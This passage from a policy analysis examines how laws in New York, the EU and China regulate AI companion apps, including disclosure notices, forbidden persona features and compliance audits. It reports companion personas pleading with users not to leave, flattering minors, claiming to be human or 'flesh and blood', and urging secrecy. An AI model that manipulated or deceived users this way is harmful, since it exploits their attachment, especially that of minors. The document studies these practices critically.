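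Rauchfleisch and Jungherr got a similar result with a chatbot that argued for a political policy. It shifted opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with one. Of the participants who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly participants felt towards the chatbot.

These were single conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, and in the last two the notice was on screen throughout. No published experiment appears to have tested reminders that interrupt a user of a companion app every few hours, so Bores's theory remains untested. It may be partly right because a message that interrupts the conversation, whatever its wording, gives the user a moment to leave. A suggestion to take a break may work better than a statement that the companion is not human. A provider could test this by giving some users the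 break reminder, others the identity notice and others a blank pause, then comparing how long they stay.

### Whether reminders could do harm

In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argued that the reminders could make matters worse. They accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, but doubt they will help much when people knowingly seek out a chatbot.

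Some argue that reminding users a companion is not human might deepen their attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. Interviews support this explanation of why people confide. A Replika user quoted in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) found it easier to open up "because she's just a bot".

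Experiments so far do not support the claim that notices saying a companion is not human make users confide more. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a small effect in the opposite direction, and Kleinert and colleagues found no significant difference in how much students disclosed to a partner labelled as an AI rather than as a human. It is also unclear why repeating something users already know would make them confide more than they do now.

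The argument about distress is more plausible. Users may draw comfort from a companion while feeling sad that it is not a person, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius says a reminder "may backfire by making them feel even more alone" if the user is already isolated. Campos-Castillo adds that it might encourage thoughts of suicide in someone who wants to join the chatbot in its own reality, and refers to a young person who expressed that wish in a final message before dying. The message is a reason for caution, but it does not show that a reminder contributed to the death.

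Nobody appears to have tested these notices on the people they concern. Kleinert and colleagues excluded students with mental health problems, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure distress. Interviewed in Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026), Campos-Castillo calls for research on the wording and timing of reminders. New York's law may have made some of this research possible. A provider that showed the notices only to users there could compare their mood, time in the app and cancellations with those of users in other states, before and after November 2025. This comparison would probably detect common reactions but not rare tragedies.

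The proposals conflict on timing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companion* suggests that legislators consider limiting periodic reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, where attachment forms. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think a reminder is most likely to hurt in a conversation about loneliness, and might do less harm in a less intense one. On present evidence, a notice at the start of a conversation seems safer, because it reaches anyone who is confused and does not interrupt a user who is describing how alone they feel.

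### Notices of risk and of purpose

A notice can also tell users something they don't already know. It might describe a risk, as California's notice about minors does, or disclose what the provider is trying to achieve.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested two risk warnings alongside the identity banner. The first said that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong. The second added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and wellbeing. Both slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again. The wish to use it again fell by 0.15 standard deviations with the first warning and 0.11 with the second. The harsher warning was no more effective.

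Neither warning changed how understood and cared for people felt, and neither reliably made them less convinced they were right or more willing to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a warning affects people's considered opinion of the chatbot, while the chatbot may influence them through feelings that the warning does not change. If so, risk warnings may do little about attachment, which depends on the same feelings.

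*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings tied to particular messages. It gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension that used a second AI model to check each reply. The extension flagged 14 kinds of problem, including flattery and claims to have human feelings, and highlighted the words concerned. After two weeks, nearly all participants reported being more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour showed no clear change overall. One participant reported putting less emotion into messages after noticing how much the chatbot flattered. An advantage of the extension is that it came from outside the company that ran the chatbot, since a provider has little reason to flag its own persona's emotional appeals.

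Disclosing a chatbot's purpose has produced the largest effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal. This group's opinions shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. Its members also found the conversation more manipulative and argued back more. They wrote slightly more messages than people who had seen no label (3.4 against 3.0), so they did not leave sooner, though everyone had to complete two rounds before they could stop.

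A comparable notice beside the example app's plea might read, "This message is designed to keep you here." No experiment seems to have tested such a notice in a companion app. The political result is encouraging because companion users, like voters, may know that the persona is software without knowing what its provider trained or instructed it to do. But voters have no bond with a campaign's chatbot, and a user who is fond of a persona may dismiss or resent the notice. The effect could also fade with repetition, as the effect of small printed warnings did for smokers.

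The notice's wording would also have to be true. If the plea came from the model's original training text, the provider could honestly deny having designed it to keep users from leaving. A legislature could avoid that dispute by requiring facts an auditor can check, such as the persona's instructions about goodbyes and whether the provider trained the model on conversation length. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr similarly argue that disclosures of purpose should be binding and open to audit.

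According to Tech Policy Press, a North Carolina bill would require providers to explain that companions are statistical models that mimic conversation and do not feel love or lust, and to obtain users' informed consent. This goes further than a notice that the companion is not human, but it does not require providers to disclose their interest in keeping the user.

### Companions that claim to be human

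A notice that a companion is not human is less useful if the persona then claims to be human. In November 2026, Andelka Phillips, a law lecturer at the University of Leicester, asked characters on five services whether they were human and published the replies in *The Ticker Tape*. On four services (Character.AI, Nastia, Nomi and Kindroid), at least one character said it was human or mostly human. Only Pi plainly answered that it was an AI.

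The replies differ in how likely they are to mislead. A Character.AI version of Oscar Wilde said it was "quite human, I assure you" and asked for better champagne, which few users would take as fact. A character on Nastia told Phillips that it was "fully flesh and blood" and asked whether she had been talking to "some sketchy characters lately". Another character on the same service said it was not quite human, so the answer may depend on which character a user chooses. A Nomi character said it was aware of its own existence but could not say whether it was an AI.

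This handful of conversations does not prove that any provider broke the law. The quoted replies don't show whether the apps displayed a notice elsewhere on the screen, which would satisfy New York law. Washington's rule on companions claiming to be human had not yet taken effect. No regulator appears to have published a systematic check of the notices or the claims.

From January, Washington's rule will be as simple to test as the bans on claiming a professional licence. It will be harder to decide what counts as a reasonable measure when users write the characters and want them to stay in role. A provider could have the app, instead of the persona, answer any sincere question about whether the companion is human, so that the persona can stay in character.

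## Laws that forbid particular persona features

A provider can comply with rules on advertising, billing and notices without changing its persona. Even if the example app's provider dropped its slogan, stated its prices clearly and showed every required notice, the persona would still plead with users whenever they said goodbye. Legislatures have begun to restrict what a persona may say and do, mainly when the user is a minor.

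New York's 2025 companion law treats unsolicited emotional questions as one of the traits that define an AI companion. Its 2026 law, which followed within a year, forbids such questions to minors. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) credits the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI, with observing this change from definition to prohibition.

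Laws that ban a persona feature by name also reduce what officials have to prove. In an unfairness case, the FTC must prove substantial injury, but under a ban officials only have to prove that the product has the feature. The debate over evidence of harm then takes place in the legislature and, in the United States, in any constitutional challenge.

### What the state laws cover

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on AI companions. Those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force, and the other nine were due to take effect in 2027. The table summarises the comparison by Tobey and colleagues, which predates New York's second law.

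| Subject | Usual rule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Chatbots that act like people and sustain a relationship over many conversations | Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction" |
| Exemptions | Business tools and narrow uses, such as a limited video game feature | Hawaii has no such exemptions |
| Crisis protocol | Providers must detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require further steps for repeated or severe signs |
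| Extra duties for minors | Reasonable measures against listed harms | New York and Rhode Island had none, and Connecticut uses a different test |
| Knowledge of age | Duties apply if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor | Colorado and Georgia also require providers to estimate age, though Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk of sexual content |

The listed harms generally include sexual content, rewards that maximise engagement, and emotional manipulation such as discouraging a child from seeking an adult's help. Washington's list matches the example app's plea most closely, because it includes simulating loneliness or guilt when a minor tries to end a conversation. These laws protect adults much less, mostly through a notice and the crisis protocol.

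A duty to take "reasonable measures" concerns a provider's effort. If a companion pleads with a minor to stay in one goodbye out of a hundred, the provider could defend itself by showing that it had instructed the model not to plead, tested the result and fixed the problems it found. The state would have to show that a careful company would have done more.

Connecticut instead bars providers from offering minors a companion if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. A provider's efforts to prevent these interactions matter less under this test, because the companion may remain capable of them anyway. A provider's own test results could prove that a harm was foreseeable, which might discourage some companies from testing. The published audit of farewell tactics would also make it hard for a provider to argue that it could not have foreseen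 a companion pleading with a user to stay.

### New York's twelve forbidden features

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, developed it with the state attorney general's office and Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*. The Assembly passed it unanimously despite opposition from technology and business groups, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

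The last text is the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). The table paraphrases its twelve "unsafe" features and adds invented examples.

| Clause | What the chatbot may not do with a minor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a | Suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions | "I get lonely while you're at school" |
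| b | State or imply a personal or professional relationship, or a role of authority | "I'm your boyfriend" |
| c | Offer personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even if asked | "Please stay, I need you" |
| d | Flatter the user or engage in sycophancy | "You're smarter than all your friends" |
| e | Raise the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a prompt | "You seem sad tonight" |
| f | Use health or personal information learned more than 12 hours ago or in any earlier session | "How is your anxiety today?" |
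| g | Deceive minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | "I'm more than a program" |
| h | Use other deceptive or relationship-simulating features that the attorney general names in regulations | Depends on the regulations |
| i | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Praise for skipping meals |
| j | Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | "Don't tell your mum about us" |
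| k | Put engagement ahead of its safety guardrails | Continuing a chat that a safety filter should have ended |
| l | Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Any such content |

Clause a goes further than a ban on posing as human, because it includes fictional characters. A chatbot that plays a detective from a novel for a 16-year-old seems to break it, even if the story is openly treated as fiction. A history tutor that answers as Abraham Lincoln might also break it.

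The law defines a covered chatbot as any generative AI system with a natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". It exempts tools for customer service, efficiency, research or technical assistance only if they cannot respond on other topics. It also exempts systems that a business uses internally.

A provider may offer the twelve features only if it has used an approved method to determine whether the user is a minor and does not know the user to be one. A provider therefore cannot avoid the law by never asking about age, and anyone who has not passed a check gets the version for minors.

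The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, along with damages, refunds, the company's profits from the violation and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The attorney general can win a penalty without showing that the feature hurt anyone or made anyone dependent. The first version of the bill would also have let individuals sue, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, but the final text provides only for suits by the attorney general.

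### Article 14 of the proposed EU KIDS Act

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, wrote in May that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. The European Commission proposed one on 17 September as part of the EU KIDS Act, which the Parliament and the member states still have to approve.

According to the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, children under 15 could not open accounts on certain social networks and video platforms by themselves. Galissaire notes that the Commission took a different approach to chatbots. It would regulate their design when minors can use them, and Article 14 sets out the main duties. Roeingh describes four:

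- **Relationships:** Providers must avoid features and behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".
- **Memory:** By default, the chatbot may not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it.
- **Risk assessment:** Providers must assess risks before release and keep monitoring them afterwards.
- **Placement:** Social networks, video platforms and games may not switch the chatbot on automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it, and opting out must be easy.

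As Roeingh reads it, Article 14 bans only designs that are likely to turn companionship or emotional engagement into dependency. According to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, which sounds stricter than the text.

An authority would need more evidence than one in New York would, because it would have to show a likely effect on users. It would need less than in an American unfairness case, because emotional dependency is itself the harm and need not be connected to lost money or illness. The trial by Kirk and colleagues would help the authority, because it found that a warmer chatbot increases attachment. A provider would reply that the participants were adults and that the trial did not test whether they found it hard to stop using the chatbot.

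Roeingh also points out that consistently agreeable, humanlike replies can make a chatbot feel like a friend, that training can produce such replies, and that Article 14 does not expressly address training. A provider might remove the instructions for a jealous character but keep a model that learned to prolong conversations. The ban on "system behaviours" would still cover what the model does, but the authority would have to detect it in the product's output.

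The monitoring duty has a larger gap because it exempts micro and small enterprises. EU law generally counts a company as small if it has fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. Some companion providers are probably that small. Dependence develops over weeks or months, so a risk assessment before release is likely to miss dependence that later monitoring would find.

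### China's rules on human-like interaction

China has the broadest rules of this kind in force. Its December 2025 draft covered AI products that engage people emotionally. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that it was unclear whether this meant only companions or almost all chatbots. The final Interim Measures, which five government bodies issued on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes the final rules, which apply to services that simulate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. The rules exclude tools for customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and research if they do not involve such interaction.

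Providers may not offer minors a virtual partner or family member. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other human-like services, and all minors must use a special mode with time limits and reminders of reality. Providers must let parents receive safety alerts, read summaries of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

Other rules also protect adults. Providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, damage users' real relationships, or use emotional manipulation to push them into unreasonable decisions against their interests. When a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the app must remind them that the content is AI-generated and show how long they have been using the app after every two hours of continuous use. Providers must also give older users guidance on healthy use.

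The rule on leaving applies directly to farewell tactics. The service must give users a convenient way to exit, such as a button, a voice command or a keyword. Once a user asks to exit, it must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the interaction. Officials can enforce this without deciding whether a plea to stay was manipulative or whether the user was dependent.

Fines are low, at up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) in serious cases and up to 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. The maximum is only slightly above New York's penalty for a single violation. The authorities can also take stronger action by suspending new registrations or ordering a provider to stop the service. Providers must file a safety assessment before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must verify the filing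 before listing the app.

The same rules ban content that undermines state power or violates "socialist core values". A government adopting the exit rule would have good reason to leave out those bans.

### One conversation under three sets of rules

Suppose a girl the provider knows to be 15 opens the example app, and the persona plays her boyfriend. It asks whether she has recovered from the panic attack she described the day before. She replies that she has told a school counsellor about it, and the persona writes that it is proud of her. It then says her best friend sounds selfish and offers its locked photo. When she says goodnight, it pleads with her to stay.

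| What the persona does | New York | Proposed EU KIDS Act | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays her boyfriend | Forbidden | Forbidden if likely to create dependency | Forbidden |
| Recalls Monday's panic attack | Forbidden | Forbidden by default, unless safety requires it | No specific ban |
| Says it is proud of her | Possibly forbidden as flattery or a claim to emotion | Probably allowed on its own | Probably allowed |
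| Calls her friend selfish | Forbidden as a personal opinion | Relevant if it pulls her away from people | Forbidden if it damages the friendship |
| Offers the locked photo | No specific ban on selling | No specific ban in Article 14 | Parents can limit spending, and manipulation is forbidden |
| Pleads with her to stay | Forbidden as an emotional appeal | Forbidden if likely to create dependency | Forbidden if her goodnight counts as a request to exit |

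The three sets of rules agree most closely on the boyfriend persona. They differ on the persona's plea to stay mainly in what an official would have to prove. In New York, a screenshot of the plea would be enough. An EU authority would also need evidence of how such pleas are likely to affect teenagers, and no trial has measured that effect. In China, the provider might argue that "goodnight" is conversation and that only pressing the exit button counts as a request to leave, but it would already have broken the law by supplying the boyfriend persona.

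The photo causes the provider the least legal trouble, although it is the only part of the conversation that directly earns money. In New York, the persona could break the law by claiming the photo shows a living person or by begging the user to buy it. Selling the same picture on an ordinary shop page might be lawful. Limits on selling to minors would have to come from other rules, such as the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act.

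### Encouragement and flattery

Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, said that several categories in New York's law are broadly worded or undefined (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The Forum gives the example of a chatbot that tells a child, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." The sentence could help a child who has just admitted to being bullied, or it could make the child more attached to the chatbot.

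An earlier draft of New York's AI chatbot law banned only flattery that took priority over the user's safety, according to *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026). The final version has no such limit, so even "That's a smart question" might violate the law.

The penalty makes the vagueness more serious. The law covers features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction, and each output may count as a separate violation. Suppose 10,000 minors in New York each receive 50 replies a day, and one reply in 1,000 contains a forbidden compliment. That would be 500 violations a day, with a theoretical maximum penalty of $12.5 million. An attorney general is unlikely to seek that much, but a cautious provider might make its chatbot curt with minors to avoid the risk.

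Adults in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found cold chatbots as helpful as warm ones, so a curt chatbot would not necessarily be worse. But the trial does not show that compliments in particular cause attachment. Restoring the safety qualifier would make the ban too narrow, because most flattery endangers nobody directly. A ban on praise that serves to prolong use or deepen attachment would address the concern better, although it would require evidence of the praise's purpose or effect.

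### Memory that also protects

On present evidence, limits on memory are harder to defend than limits on warmth, because memory had little effect on attachment in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

Memory can also protect a child. The Future of Privacy Forum imagines a child who mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. New York's law has no exception for safety, so it seems to forbid the chatbot from using what the child said earlier to warn them. The law also doesn't define a "session", so the chatbot might not be allowed to use even information from an hour earlier if the child closed the app in between.

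The problem is more serious when, in Roeingh's example, a child confides suicidal thoughts one evening and returns the next day. Article 14 would allow the chatbot to take the earlier conversation into account, but New York apparently would not. A new statement of intent would still trigger the crisis protocol under New York's 2025 law. Oregon requires further intervention when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources. If the user does so on different days, a provider may need memory in Oregon that it cannot use with a minor in New York.

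The EU's version is better on this point, though a provider could interpret the safety exception broadly enough to justify remembering everything. A narrower design would store warning signs separately and let only the crisis system use them. The persona could then refer the child to help without asking about her anxiety every evening as a boyfriend would.

### General-purpose chatbots

Both New York's law and Article 14 cover general-purpose chatbots, which many adults use for company. Galissaire reports that 14% of French 11- and 12-year-olds who use generative AI confide in it.

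Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says New York's law could force companies to restrict tutoring, homework and coding tools. The exemptions offer these products little protection, because a tutor that can chat about anything does not qualify. Much of the burden would come from the clauses on opinions and flattery. A coding assistant has little need to claim to be lonely, but it may well need to give an opinion on which of two programs is better.

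A narrow definition can instead cover too little. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate Functionality* describes criticism of a British plan for age limits on features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction". ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini might fall outside that definition even though people use them as companions. China's exclusions carry some of the same risk, for example if a pupil starts to confide in a homework app every night.

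The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* supports covering companions and general chatbots in one framework. A single framework seems right for behaviour such as pleading or urging secrecy, which is no more useful in a homework tool than in a companion. Limits on opinions and memory make a general assistant less useful and would be easier to justify for products sold as companions.

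### Age checks and adults

New York's ban affects adults, who must pass an age check before a provider may give them the forbidden features. Until the attorney general's rules on age checks take effect, a provider must offer more than one method. At least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the provider. The provider may not rely on a user's own claim to be an adult, though it may accept a claim to be a minor. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires keeping it.

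These conditions answer only part of the privacy objection. Someone who talks to a companion about their sexuality or a failing marriage may not want to be checked at all, and collecting identity data carries risks even when it is brief. An adult who refuses the check can still use a general chatbot's version for minors and lose little. But refusing effectively shuts them out of the example app, because a persona without feelings, opinions or memories can hardly serve as a partner.

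This law does not protect adults once they have passed the check, so a provider may let its persona plead with a 19-year-old without limit. Article 14 would not protect that user either, unless the provider chose to build one version for everyone. Of the three sets of rules, only China's directly protect an adult who wants to leave.

A legislature that thinks adults should be free to choose an affectionate persona could still adopt China's exit rule, because the rule doesn't stop anyone from having a virtual partner or require an age check. In the United States, a rule on ending conversations also seems easier to defend under the First Amendment than New York's restrictions on what a chatbot says.

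### Whether parents should decide instead

ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) argues that bans keep young people from legitimate uses of chatbots, require troublesome age checks and often also restrict general-purpose products. In its later paper, ITIF says that parental controls account better for the differences between families and children. A parent might reasonably let a shy 17-year-old practise difficult conversations with a companion but block the same product for a 13-year-old who has stopped seeing friends, a distinction that a statute treating everyone under 18 alike cannot make. The trials on adults found temporary relief from loneliness and no harm to emotional health on average, which makes a uniform ban harder to justify.

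Supporters can answer that parents cannot control what they do not know about, and French parents substantially underestimated how many 11- and 12-year-olds used AI every week. Conversations with a companion are private, and a persona may tell a child to keep them secret. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo on the New York bill describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users try to leave and use guilt to prolong use. The provider decides whether a persona pleads with users to stay, and it can remove such pleas for every child at once. Waiting for trials on minors could also delay regulation indefinitely.

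The supporters' case is strongest for pleas, secrecy and sexual content, because these offer children little that parents would want to keep. The value of praise, opinions and memory depends on the child and the use, so ITIF's case is strongest there. China's rules combine the two approaches by banning virtual partners and using parental controls for the rest.

### How a provider could prove compliance

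A regulator can test a persona by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' farewell audit. The audit collected 200 replies per app, which is enough to detect a tactic that appears in a third of replies but too few to prove that a tactic never appears. If an auditor sends 200 goodbyes and gets no pleas to stay, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the auditor would need about 3,000 goodbyes without a plea.

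Under a law that requires reasonable measures, 3,000 test goodbyes without a violation would be strong evidence for the provider. They would help less in New York, because a single forbidden output to a real child might still be a violation. The auditor would also have to test accounts registered to minors, many different characters, and conversations that continue over several weeks, because a provider could otherwise pass with its mildest character and a new user. The auditor would have to repeat the tests after each change to the model.

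Benchmarks can cover more kinds of behaviour. In 2025, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face published INTIMA, a benchmark of 368 prompts based on 31 behaviours that occur when people treat chatbots as companions. They classify each reply by whether it reinforces companionship, maintains boundaries or does neither. In all four models they tested, replies reinforcing companionship were much more common. INTIMA could help a regulator compare products on clauses such as New York's ban on claiming a relationship. It is less useful for Article 14, because replies to isolated prompts cannot show whether a user becomes dependent over months.

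Both methods require someone to decide which replies are forbidden. This is fairly easy for "Please don't leave" but much harder for flattery. When Rauh and colleagues audited companion apps, even trained researchers sometimes disagreed about manipulation. A regulator could reduce such disputes by publishing examples with its own verdicts before enforcing the law.

Rules that Colorado's attorney general proposed on 11 August 2026 may provide some of that detail, and Tobey and colleagues think they may shape enforcement. Rules are particularly useful where a statute uses words such as "reasonable", because a provider can then find out what the state expects before it is sued.

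California's SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, requires chatbot providers to assess risks to children, show how they have tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. Brinsa notes that New York has no comparable process for a company to rely on. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would also require independent audits, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would require independent testing before release.

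If the law gave auditors access to a company's internal records, they could find out things that outsiders cannot, such as whether a persona's plea came from a written instruction or from training. An auditor who saw only the company's policies would learn little about what the persona says to children. The auditor's independence matters too, since a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may look for a lenient one.

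Private lawsuits can also enforce these rules, even when regulators have other priorities. California's SB 243 allows such suits but contains few rules on persona features. Besides notices, it requires a crisis protocol and, for known minors, measures against sexually explicit images. Legislators removed a provision on unpredictable rewards before passing the bill. No court appears to have decided a claim under the law. A teenager who stayed up all night because of the example app's plea could not sue under SB 243 over the plea alone, because the law does not forbid it. The plea would be illegal in New York, but the teenager would have to persuade the attorney general to bring the case.
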